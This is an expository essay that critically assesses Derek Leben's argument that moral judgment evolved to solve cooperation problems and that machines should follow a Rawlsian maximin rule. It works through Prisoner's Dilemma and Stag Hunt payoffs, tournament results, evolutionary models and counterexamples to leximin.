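# Derek Leben's argument that morality is a solution to cooperation problems

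## What is Leben's argument, and what counts as a cooperation problem?

Derek Leben is a philosopher who works on machine ethics, the study of how autonomous machines should choose when their choices can hurt people. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) argues that humans make moral judgments because such judgments got self-interested creatures to cooperate, and that engineers can use this origin to decide which moral theory to build into a machine. He settles on a version of the theory of John Rawls, an American political philosopher. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls worked out principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know who they were. Leben's resulting rule is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

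Leben's argument begins with the practical problem of what a robot should do when its moral rules conflict. For example, a household robot buys groceries, then gives two-thirds of them to two homeless men it passes on the way home. Its designers had given it one rule against violating property and another against letting people suffer, and it could not follow both. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority, but the moral theories that might settle the question disagree.

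Leben shows how far they disagree with a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond at the cost of some wet clothes. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness and suffering they cause, makes this a sum. Leben puts the ruined shoes and a few days' annoyance at 260 units and the child's death at 4.1 million: 500,000 for the death itself, plus 50,000 for each of the 72 years the child would have lived. On those figures the passer-by should wade in unless the child's chance of surviving alone is above 99.994 percent. Natural rights libertarianism forbids crossing another person's rights without consent and imposes no duty to help, so the passer-by may walk on. Kantian ethics rejects actions that involve an inconsistency in the agent's own intentions. Leben thinks a Kantian program might also let the child drown,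 since there is nothing inconsistent about wanting dry shoes. (That is a harsh reading. Kant himself argued for a duty to help others.)

Consistency is far too weak a standard for choosing a machine's moral theory, although philosophy teachers often tell students to pick whichever theory they like, so long as they accept everything that follows from it. Leben invents "tacotilitarianism", on which an action is right if it increases the number of tacos in the universe. The theory contains no contradiction, but nobody believes it. Requiring agreement with common intuitions rules out tacotilitarianism, but it doesn't decide between utilitarianism, libertarianism and Kantianism, whose followers all condemn murder and assault. Observation can't settle the disagreement either, because people who disagree about morality usually have the same facts in front of them, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman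 pointed out in 1977. Training a machine on human judgments still requires somebody to decide which judgments are good examples, since a great many people have approved of slavery.

Leben therefore looks for a way to measure moral theories that doesn't depend on any of them. Engineers can say as a matter of fact that glass is a worse material for a suspension bridge than steel, because a bridge has a purpose. If moral theories have a purpose too, we can compare them by how well they serve it.

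### The argument in five steps

1. Moral judgment is an adaptation. Natural selection, cultural selection or both produced it because it led self-interested organisms to cooperate.
2. Moral theories are attempts to clarify these judgments and to extend them to cases where the judgments conflict or give no answer.
3. People can therefore score a moral theory by how well it produces cooperation.
4. Rawlsian contractarianism, the theory that right actions follow rules self-interested people would choose without knowing who they are, scores best.
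5. Designers should therefore build machines that follow its rule, which goes by the name of maximin.

The evidence for step 1 is mainly a resemblance between everyday moral rules and successful strategies in repeated games. Step 2 is a claim about where theories come from, and for this Leben relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt gave people a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. People condemned the pair and offered reasons that the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of abnormalities in their children. They kept condemning the pair even after they ran out of reasons. Leben reports the same pattern in his own classes whenever students defend eating meat.

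He concludes that moral theories are rationalizations. People produce them to justify judgments they already hold, and the stated reason is not what causes the judgment. He does not mean this as an insult, because looking for a consistent justification also leads people beyond their first reactions. Still, the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Students improvising in a seminar are a poor model for philosophers who spend decades on a theory, and utilitarians are known for accepting results of their theory that most people find intuitively wrong. It is easier to accept that people build theories by starting from shared judgments and trying to generalize them. On that weaker claim, a theory may have acquired a separate purpose as it developed, which would weaken the link to step 3.

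In step 3, Leben also infers what a good moral theory should do from what morality evolved to do, and philosophers have long distrusted this kind of inference. He says that anyone who rejects the link between ethics and cooperation can read the rest as "cooperation for robots". On that reading, step 4 would still hold as a result about games, but step 5 would apply only to designers who already want cooperation more than, for example, the greatest total benefit.

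### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Leben uses "cooperation" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. He excludes cases where self-interest alone leads two people to work together for mutual benefit. In his example, David and Tamler both like skydiving. Each would most like to jump together (3), then to jump alone (2), then to watch the other jump (1), and least of all for nobody to jump (0). Each does better by jumping whatever the other does, so both jump and get their favourite outcome without needing morality.

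Self-interest here covers anything a person prefers, so someone who would rather volunteer at a homeless shelter than stay home with cat videos is also acting on self-interest. For the most part, the numbers only rank outcomes, so a 2 is better than a 1 but not necessarily twice as good.

A cooperation problem arises when each person's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to bring it in. Neither cares about the other, and neither trusts the other to return a favour once his own harvest is safe. So neither helps, and both lose their corn.

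The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of this situation. Two players, whom Leben calls Ethan and Sean, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Ethan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Sean cooperates | Sean defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ethan defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sean does not know what Ethan will do, but defecting is better for him either way. He gets 3 rather than 2 if Ethan cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if Ethan defects. Game theorists call such a choice a strictly dominating strategy. Ethan's position is the same, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

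Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

Yet both players would prefer 2, 2. A change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off is called a Pareto-improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 is a universal Pareto-improvement because everyone gains. Moving from mutual defection to an outcome where Sean exploits Ethan would raise Sean from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 3, but it isn't a Pareto-improvement because Ethan would drop from 1 to 0. Requiring only that no further Pareto-improvement be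 possible would not rule out exploitation, because once Sean has 3, any change that helps Ethan makes Sean worse off. Mutual cooperation stands out because both players prefer it to mutual defection, which is where self-interest leaves them.

Playing the game repeatedly does not by itself lead Ethan and Sean to cooperate. If they know that they will play exactly 47 rounds, both should defect in the 47th, since there is no later round in which to punish a defection. Because they will defect in the 47th round whatever happens in the 46th, they should defect in the 46th too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning requires a known final round, but Leben notes that people who deal with each other repeatedly seldom know which meeting will be the last.

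### The definition, and the Stag Hunt

Leben defines a cooperation problem as any interaction between self-interested organisms that has a Nash equilibrium on which a universal Pareto-improvement exists. By his standard, referred to here as the cooperation test, a moral theory succeeds if it selects the universal Pareto-improvement over the equilibrium in such interactions.

The definition covers the Stag Hunt as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters each decide whether to pursue a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

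| | Sean hunts stag | Sean hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ethan hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither hunter gains by cheating, because if Sean goes for the stag, Ethan does best to go for it too, getting 2 rather than 1. If Sean goes for the hare, Ethan does best to do the same, getting 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in which the players make definite choices, with payoffs of 2, 2 and 1, 1. In a third, each hunter flips a coin. A hunter facing a coin-flipper can expect 1 on average from either choice, so he has no reason to change. This equilibrium requires the numbers to measure how much the hunters want each outcome, not just how they rank them. Two coin-flippers will both go for the stag only a quarter of the time.

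Leben's formal definition of a cooperation problem requires only an equilibrium that everyone likes less than some other outcome. The Stag Hunt clearly qualifies, because hunting hare is an equilibrium and both players would prefer the stag, though Leben calls it a weaker version. Elsewhere he describes cooperation problems as situations in which selfish action leads to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. The Stag Hunt is a borderline case under that description, since selfish hunters who trust each other will both hunt the stag.

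A moral rule has to do different things in the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has to get Sean to give up a gain, even if he is certain that Ethan will cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, Sean only needs to be confident that Ethan will show up. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has argued that the Stag Hunt is the better model of much of social life. If he is right, morality may work in large part by assuring people that others will cooperate, rather than by restraining greed.

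### What Leben takes from Rawls

In Rawls's original position, people imagine choosing the rules they will live under from behind a veil of ignorance. The veil hides everything that distinguishes them from one another, such as age, ethnicity, religion and life plans, but leaves them with general facts about human needs and societies. Leben treats this much as an engineer might, as a solution to the cooperation problem in which "anonymity produces cooperation". Players cheat because their interests diverge, so the veil hides their differences and keeps the interests they share. Nobody in the original position would agree to enslave all Norwegians, for example, because they might be Norwegian themselves.

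The choosers distribute primary goods, which are goods everyone needs whatever else they want. Leben lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Televisions do not qualify, since some people have no use for them.

Maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", is the rule that selects the option whose worst-off person does best. Suppose one action gives four people 5, 2, 9 and 8 units of some primary good, and another gives them 4, 6, 5 and 3. The first produces the larger total, 24 against 18, but maximin selects the second because its worst-off person gets 3 units rather than 2.

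Leben calls his theory "contractarianism", which can mislead. Philosophers often reserve that term for the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier, in which people who know their own situation bargain for their own advantage, and a stronger party can hold out for better terms. They use "contractualism" for theories on which the right principles are those that people could agree to as equals, and many of them place Rawls there. Leben defines contractarianism by what all self-interested and rational agents would agree to in an idealized bargaining scenario. The self-interest resembles Hobbes's view, but the scenario is the original position, where strong players cannot exploit advantages that the veil of ignorance hides from them. This puts his theory close to what others call contractualism. The difference also matters to his argument, because Ethan and Sean know who they are when they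 play, unlike the choosers behind the veil.

### The argument in Leben's other work

Leben was using the maximin rule before he published this defence of it. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, considered unavoidable collisions in which any action harms either pedestrians or passengers. The vehicle would estimate each person's probability of survival under each available action and calculate which action a self-interested person would accept from an original position. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) discussed the proposal alongside a "Randian" algorithm that puts the driver first, and judged it eminently feasible. In the paper, Leben takes from Rawls the assumption that self-interested choosers would use maximin. He already knew the literature on cooperation, since he cites Gauthier, Skyrms and the economist Ken Binmore. His book has a 2019 copyright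 date but was out by August 2018, when Byford (2018) interviewed him about it in *How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben*. In the book, Leben supports the assumption by arguing that maximin is the rule that produces cooperation.

It is unclear whether Leben still bases his theory on the reason he gave in 2018. His later book, *AI Fairness* (MIT Press, 2025), is about algorithms that help to decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, written for Leben's university, Carnegie Mellon, describes a theory that draws on Rawls and includes autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact among its core principles. An interview summary, Bridging the Gaps' *AI Fairness* (2025), also treats Rawls as central, and focuses on the choice between measures of fairness that cannot all be met at once. Both accounts show that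 Leben still draws on Rawls, but neither mentions cooperation or maximin.

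## Did moral judgment evolve to solve cooperation problems?

Leben borrows his method from research on birds. In the 1970s, biologists led by John Krebs worked out how a great tit should forage to get the most food for the least energy. Their equations covered the energy in each kind of prey, the effort of catching it and how often the bird comes across it. When they varied these quantities in the laboratory, the birds' choices matched the predictions well. Behavioural ecologists call this method optimality modeling. When an animal's behaviour matches the best solution to a problem, they infer that the animal adapted in response to that problem.

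Leben argues that morality solves the problem of cooperation, and he takes the solution from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Every program played every other, and the one with the highest overall score won. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both.

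Leben compares this program with what the legal scholar John Mikhail calls moral grammar, the largely unconscious categories and rules by which people sort actions into wrong and permissible. Mikhail thinks moral judgment works in a similar way to language, where English speakers can turn a statement into a question without being able to state the rule. The central category is harmful battery, which means intentionally causing someone physical damage, by contact and without their consent. Leben builds two rules from this category and compares them with the two rules of Tit-for-Tat.

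| Moral grammar | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|
| If someone has not committed battery on you, you may not commit battery on them | If the other player has not defected, cooperate |
| If someone has committed battery on you, you may commit battery on them | If the other player has defected, defect |

Leben thinks this similarity would be extremely improbable if cooperation problems had played no part in the history of moral judgment. He does not say whether moral judgment evolved through genes or culture, since ideas that help the people who hold them can also spread by imitation. The general hypothesis is popular. When he polled his audience at a meeting of moral psychologists in 2017, all but one person agreed with it.

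### How close is the match?

Leben admits that this argument is not conclusive, because any two systems probably share some structure if they are described generally enough. This is a bigger concession than he suggests. Krebs's equations predicted how the birds would change their behaviour when the experimenters changed the prey, and the birds could have proved the prediction wrong by behaving differently. Leben instead compares one fixed pair of rules with another, and he chose how much detail to include in both.

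Tit-for-Tat requires retaliation, whereas the moral rule only permits it, so a person who never hits back obeys both moral rules. In the repeated game that person is playing unconditional cooperation, which can do very badly. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, ran 18 standard strategies against one another with occasional errors in the moves, and unconditional cooperation came last. Leben could reply that people are more eager to punish than the rule suggests. Many experimental subjects will pay to punish free riders, which keeps cooperation high. But then the resemblance to Tit-for-Tat lies in the urge to punish, which is not part of the moral rule.

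Defection is also a much wider category than battery. Hume's farmer who stays at home while his neighbour's corn rots has defected, but he hasn't touched anyone. Leben has a variant rule for harm by omission, but it too requires physical damage. Both of his main rules also concern battery "on you", while people readily condemn an attack on a stranger. Tit-for-Tat has no equivalent of this, since it responds only to its own partner's previous move.

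Unlike Tit-for-Tat, people distinguish a deliberate blow from a stumble. This difference supports Leben's suggestion that moral grammar is an improved version of the strategy, "Tit for Intentional Tat", which addresses a real weakness in the original.

### Is Tit-for-Tat the best strategy?

If Ethan and Sean both play Tit-for-Tat and Ethan defects once by accident, Sean copies the defection in the next round while Ethan copies Sean's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round. If a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0, each averages 1.5 per round instead of the 2 he would get from steady cooperation. A second accident can leave them both defecting, for 1 each per round.

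Rogers and colleagues measured how much errors lowered Tit-for-Tat's score, using Axelrod's own payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-Tat averaged 2.65 points a round without errors and 2.25 with them. Unconditional defection scored 2.28 with errors, slightly more than Tit-for-Tat.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated evolving populations and found that a different rule did unexpectedly well. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats a move that scored 3 or 2 and changes one that scored 1 or 0. If Ethan defects by accident, he scores 3 and defects again, while Sean scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1, so both switch back to cooperating. But a player who accidentally defects against a partner who never retaliates will go on exploiting that partner indefinitely. If this strategy is optimal, then an optimal strategy breaks the first rule of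 Leben's moral grammar. It isn't optimal everywhere, however. When Rogers and colleagues tested 18 strategies with errors, it came 14th, one place below random play.

How well a strategy does depends heavily on which other strategies it plays against. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. So Axelrod's result was not just luck, but the field was unusually cooperative. The programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average, and many of their designers already knew that Tit-for-Tat had won the first tournament. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Borufsen's ranked highest of the original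 entries, in 16th place.

The people who wrote the entries in Axelrod's tournaments already believed in returning favours and punishing cheats. Tit-for-Tat may have done well partly because it played against programs written by people with those beliefs. If so, the match between morality and the winning strategy is less surprising than Leben takes it to be in his optimality argument.

Later tournaments included programs that computers had trained by trial and error. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and Tit-for-Tat never won. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew random fields from 195 strategies and ran about 45,600 tournaments, with and without errors and with fixed or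 uncertain endings. No strategy did well in all of these conditions, and plain Tit-for-Tat was not among the top 15 in any of them. (The trained programs had some home advantage, having practised against strategies from the same collection.)

Leben claims that strategies *with features like* Tit-for-Tat's are optimal, and part of this claim still holds. Glynatsi and colleagues still recommend reciprocating, and not defecting first unless errors are common or matches are short. But they also found that strategies do better if they are clever and "a little bit envious", where Axelrod had advised against both. In the enlarged tournament of Knight and colleagues, the best programs cooperated with one another and apparently took advantage of weaker players. Another result from Glynatsi and colleagues is more favorable to Leben. In their tournaments with errors and a fixed number of rounds, the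 top strategy was DBS, which Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed to tell accidental defections from intended ones. Moral grammar also makes this distinction, while Tit-for-Tat does not. However, DBS missed the top 15 when matches with errors also had uncertain endings.

Leben also appeals to a 2004 anniversary tournament. He quotes a 2012 review which found that 73 of the tournament's 223 entries built on Tit-for-Tat and that Axelrod's advice still held. However, the winning programs colluded. A group at the University of Southampton, including Rogers, entered four teams of 28 programs each, just over half the field. Each program opened with a coded sequence of moves so that teammates could recognize one another. Ordinary members then cooperated with their leader while it defected against them, and they defected against every outsider.

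Southampton's programs took the top three places, and the best of them scored 117,057 points, according to two rival entrants (Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again, came fourth with 100,611 points. An enhanced Tit-for-Tat finished seven points behind it.

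The review was right about the ingredients, since Rogers and colleagues report that their winning leader played Tit-for-Tat against outsiders. But the leader's advantage came from teammates who sacrificed themselves for it and defected against cooperative strangers. This collusion was possible only because the organizers allowed multiple entries, but the result is still relevant to human beings, because families and gangs also favour their own members at the expense of outsiders.

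### Evolution can settle on different social contracts

Even without errors or collusion, repeated play has no single solution. By the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium so long as it gives each of them more than mutual defection would. Suppose Ethan always cooperates, while Sean cooperates twice and then defects in every third round. Ethan averages 1.33 per round and Sean 2.33. If Ethan ever defects, Sean will defect forever and Ethan will get only 1 per round, so Ethan does better by continuing to cooperate. The arrangement is unequal, but it is a universal Pareto-improvement on mutual defection.

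Evolution may not reach any of the cooperative equilibria. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, considers a population containing only Tit-for-Tat players and unconditional defectors, with a 60 percent chance after each round that the pair will play another. Over a whole encounter, two Tit-for-Tat players expect 7.5 points each and two defectors expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector expects 7 and the Tit-for-Tat player 4. These payoffs make a Stag Hunt. Each strategy is stable once everyone plays it, and Tit-for-Tat spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population already plays it. A population that starts half and half ends in universal defection. Cooperators can avoid this outcome if they mostly meet each other, for example because they live close together or can choose their partners. Spite can persist when unlike types meet more often than they would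 by chance.

Skyrms also models how people divide what they produce. Two players each demand a third, a half or two-thirds of some good, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. In one stable outcome, everybody demands half. In another, half the population demands two-thirds and the other half demands one-third. Players who demand two-thirds get it only when they meet someone who demands one-third, which happens half the time, so both types average one-third. Somebody who demands half in this population averages only a quarter. Nobody gains by changing alone, yet everyone would be better off if they all demanded half. This is a cooperation problem by Leben's definition, and evolution can leave a population stuck in it for a long time.

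Visible differences between people can make inequality more efficient. In a model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, each player carries one of two initially meaningless tags. Players can end up sharing equally with those who have the same tag, while in dealings between the two groups, one always demands two-thirds and the other accepts a third. The modelers regard this as the emergence of social classes. But when players bargain with their neighbours on a grid and copy whoever is doing best nearby, equal division quickly takes over. Skyrms concludes that different social contracts evolve in different circumstances and that existing ones "are not altogether admirable". A norm may therefore exist because of selection for cooperation and still disadvantage the people at the bottom.

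### Evidence from human societies

Games can show only what might have evolved. The broadest evidence about actual morals comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), which searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral evaluations of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 evaluations it found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where open theft could win admiration as a show of dominance. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using software to count morally relevant words, and again found most of the seven values in most societies.

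This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality is *for* cooperation. The researchers began with a list of cooperative behaviours, so they could not find out how many moral rules have nothing to do with cooperation. Their idea of cooperation is also much wider than Leben's. It includes helping relatives, which natural selection can favour without repayment, and simple coordination, which Leben leaves out because self-interest is enough to produce it. Deference to superiors fits Skyrms's unequal contracts at least as well as it fits Tit-for-Tat.

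Kinship also affects the judgments that Leben discusses. April Bleske-Rechek and colleagues (2010) asked people whether they would divert a runaway trolley away from a group and onto one person. About 77 percent said they would if the one person was a stranger, 52 percent if it was a cousin and 34 percent if it was a parent or sibling. Leben treats this preference for relatives as a bias that engineers should keep out of machines, but it also suggests that selection has shaped moral decisions through something other than reciprocity.

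Sexual and religious prohibitions are even harder to connect with cooperation. Leben replies that people who condemn an "impure" act usually imagine a victim, and cites experiments by Kurt Gray and colleagues. In *Moral disciplining*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023) argue instead that people condemn indulgence because they think it weakens the self-control that cooperation requires. If either view is right, these prohibitions may reflect beliefs about harm or cooperation, and those beliefs could be false.

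Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) explain fairness without Tit-for-Tat in *A mutualistic approach to morality*. Ethan and Sean have only each other to work with, but people can often choose their partners. Someone who takes too much loses partners to fairer rivals, and someone who accepts too little gives up gains available elsewhere. Baumard and colleagues argue that this competition favoured a genuine concern for fairness, and they point to experiments in which people who have earned money together tend to divide it according to what each contributed. André and colleagues (2022) develop the idea in *An evolutionary contractualist theory of morality*. They propose that people judge actions much as if they were checking whether those actions fit a mutually beneficial agreement.

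Partner choice suits Leben's wider project better than his comparison with Tit-for-Tat, because it explains why moral judgments might resemble the terms of a contract. But the parties to this contract know who they are and what advantages they have, which Rawls's veil of ignorance would hide from them. Competition for partners pushes them towards equal terms when their alternatives are equally good, but a person with better alternatives can demand better terms.

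The evidence supports the claim that the benefits of cooperation, broadly understood, shaped much of what people judge to be right. It does not show that moral grammar is an optimal strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, or that moral judgment evolved only to produce universal Pareto-improvements. Leben needs something close to the latter claim for his cooperation test to be the only standard for moral theories rather than one of several.

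## Does the demand for cooperation favour maximin over rival theories?

Leben scores moral theories by applying the cooperation test to small games. Utilitarianism selects the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation totals 4, exploitation 3 and mutual defection 2, so utilitarianism selects mutual cooperation and passes. It also passes the Stag Hunt, where catching the stag together totals 4 and no other outcome totals more than 2.

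Leben makes it fail by raising a single payoff. In his Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma, Sean gets 1,000 rather than 3 if he defects while Ethan cooperates.

| | Sean cooperates | Sean defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1000 |
| Ethan defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player still does better by defecting, and both still prefer 2, 2 to 1, 1. But the highest total is now 1,000, so a utilitarian would tell Ethan to cooperate and let Sean exploit him. Maximin selects mutual cooperation, where nobody gets less than 2. Leben's scores are as follows:

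| Game | Utilitarianism | Libertarianism | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | passes | passes | passes |
| Stag Hunt | passes | fails | passes |
| Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma | fails | passes | passes |

Libertarianism fails the Stag Hunt because it gives a hunter no reason to hunt the stag. If he goes after a hare instead, he gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does, so he takes nothing from anyone and violates no rights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Leben thinks the exploiter gains at the partner's expense, which does violate the partner's rights.

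The payoffs alone don't settle that, though. Neither of Hume's farmers violates the other's rights by refusing to help, so a libertarian would have to permit the refusal unless they had made a binding agreement. A binding agreement would work just as well for the stag hunters.

Leben leaves out virtue ethics because it makes no definite predictions, and he doesn't score Kantian ethics. But a vaguely Kantian rule, "do whatever would turn out best if everyone did the same", selects cooperation in all three games, so maximin's perfect score is less impressive than it looks in the table.

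### Ranks, amounts and compensation

Until this point in the book, Leben's payoffs only rank outcomes, so a payoff of 1,000 means no more than a payoff of 3 would. The Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma depends on real amounts. Leben admits in a note that the switch is "potentially objectionable", but utilitarians can't reasonably object, because they can't add up ranks either. The figure also doesn't need to be as high as 1,000. If the other payoffs stay the same, any payoff above 4 for Sean gives exploitation the highest total.

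Maximin only works if amounts can be compared between people, because applying it means judging whether Ethan's 2 is more than Sean's 1. Leben's solution is to count only primary goods, which he assumes everyone values equally.

A utilitarian could reply that Sean should compensate Ethan. If Sean gives Ethan half of his 1,000, both end up with 500, which each prefers to 2. But maximin also favours that outcome, so the theories differ only when Sean can't or won't share. Utilitarianism also gives Sean no reason to share if a unit is worth as much to him as to Ethan, since the total is 1,000 either way. And nobody can compensate Ethan if he has lost his life.

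### Leximin and its proof

Maximin needs a tie-break for cases where the worst-off do equally badly. Leben's 2017 rule was to remove every copy of the tied value and compare what remained. He gives this up in the book because of a case in which three people could receive either (1, 2, 2) or (1, 1, 2). Both options have a minimum of 1. Removing the 1s leaves a minimum of 2 in both, and removing the 2s leaves nothing to compare, so the choice is made by a coin flip. Yet the first option is better for the second person and worse for nobody.

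Leximin covers only one copy of the tied value at a time. That leaves (2, 2) against (1, 2), and the first option wins.

Leben offers a proof that leximin always gets such cases right. Suppose outcome A is a Pareto-improvement on outcome B. If we list the payoffs in each from lowest to highest and compare the lists position by position, A's payoff is never lower than B's and is higher in at least one position, so leximin selects A.

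The proof skips a step, since the worst-off person in A may not be the worst-off person in B, but the step is easy to supply. If everyone has at least as much in A as in B, then A cannot have more people below any given level than B has, so no position on A's list can be lower than the same position on B's. A's total is higher, so at least one position must be higher.

The proof shows that leximin never selects an outcome if a Pareto-improvement on it is available. Leben makes the stronger claim that leximin produces cooperation in any cooperation game. These claims differ because an exploitative outcome can also leave no room for a Pareto-improvement.

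### A Prisoner's Dilemma that leximin fails

The following counterexample is constructed here and is not Leben's. Ann has very little and Ben has a lot. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 11 | 0, 12 |
| Ann defects | 5, 5 | 1, 10 |

This is a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann does better by defecting whether Ben cooperates (5 rather than 2) or defects (1 rather than 0). Ben also does better by defecting, whether Ann cooperates (12 rather than 11) or defects (10 rather than 5). If both are self-interested, they both defect, and Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 10, although both would prefer the 2 and 11 they would get if they both cooperated.

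Leximin fails the cooperation test in this game. It selects the outcome 5, 5, because the worst-off person gets 5 there and at most 2 in any other outcome. But in that outcome Ben cooperates while Ann defects, and he gets half of what he would have had if both had defected. Utilitarianism passes the test because mutual cooperation has the highest total, 13, compared with 12 and 10 for the two kinds of exploitation and 11 for mutual defection.

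Many Rawlsians would be happy with 5, 5, since it is equal and Ben can bear the loss. Leben can't endorse it so easily, because he faults utilitarianism for letting one player exploit the other to raise the total, and here leximin allows exploitation to raise the minimum.

### Gains compared with what?

Leximin does better if it compares gains and losses rather than final amounts. Relative to mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives Ann and Ben +1 each. Exploitation by Ann gives her +4 and Ben -5, and exploitation by Ben gives Ann -1 and him +2, so leximin selects mutual cooperation.

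This repair works in every cooperation problem. A cooperation problem, by definition, has at least one outcome that makes everybody better off than the equilibrium, so the smallest gain anyone receives in that outcome is above zero. In any outcome that fails to benefit everybody, the smallest gain is zero or less. Leximin therefore always selects a universal Pareto-improvement.

Leben counts gains and losses, but measures them from the state people are already in. In his example, one person starts with 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action brings everybody to 30. Another raises the first person to 99 and the rest to 10. The first action has the larger net gain, 65 against 34 (Leben writes 16, but the figures in his table add up to 34). He prefers the second because the first takes 60 units from the person who started with 90.

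That seems reasonable for health, but the same method can protect an exploiter. Suppose Sean is exploiting Ethan, so that Sean has 3 and Ethan has 0. Moving to mutual cooperation would give Ethan 2 more and Sean 1 less. Leaving things alone makes nobody worse off, so leximin leaves Ethan with 0. Yet Leben says elsewhere in the book that a slave owner morally ought to free his slaves.

Leben can partly avoid this problem. Wealth beyond essential resources is not a primary good, so if Sean would lose only luxuries, his loss doesn't count. This would resolve the case of a rich plantation owner, but not that of an exploiter who depends on his victim for food or medical care.

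Rawls avoided the problem by using a different benchmark. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measured gains against equal division rather than against people's present situation. In an unjust society, earlier injustices give some people more bargaining power than others, and this taints whatever they agree to.

Rawls's benchmark fits his theory better than either of the others does, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone ends up better off than at the equilibrium. Measuring gains from the equilibrium does guarantee this, but it also keeps whatever inequality the equilibrium contains. Ann ends up with 2 and Ben with 11. So the version of leximin that always passes Leben's test lets Ben keep an advantage that the veil of ignorance was supposed to hide.

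Another difficulty comes from applying maximin to one decision at a time. A forum post, *Towards Just AI Systems*, names Leben among those who do this and objects that a rule can be satisfied in every decision but not overall. Suppose Ann and Ben face two decisions. In the first they can have 1 each, or Ann can have 10 and Ben nothing. In the second they can have 1 each, or Ben can have 10 and Ann nothing. Maximin chooses 1 each both times, for a total of 2 each, but choosing the unequal option both times would have given them 10 each. Leben's method for planning several steps ahead doesn't help, because it compares the lowest payoff at each step.

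### Other rules that pass

If gains over the equilibrium are what matter, leximin has competitors. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose, among the outcomes where nobody loses, the one with the highest product of their gains. This product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so Nash's rule selects a universal Pareto-improvement whenever one exists.

David Gauthier's rule looks at concessions. A person's relative concession is the part of their largest possible gain that they give up, and Gauthier minimizes the largest one. Someone who gains nothing has conceded 100 percent, so any outcome where everyone gains something is better by this rule. (Gauthier would first correct the starting point for advantages that people had obtained by making others worse off.)

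In one game, Ann and Ben each name one of three agreements or refuse to deal. If both name the same agreement, they get it, and otherwise they get nothing. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium because neither can reach an agreement alone. All three agreements are universal Pareto-improvements on mutual refusal.

| Agreement (Ann, Ben) | Lowest gain | Product of gains | Largest relative concession | Total gain |
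|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 4 | 20 | 64% | 9 |
| 3, 10 | 3 | 30 | 29% | 13 |
| 1, 14 | 1 | 14 | 75% | 15 |

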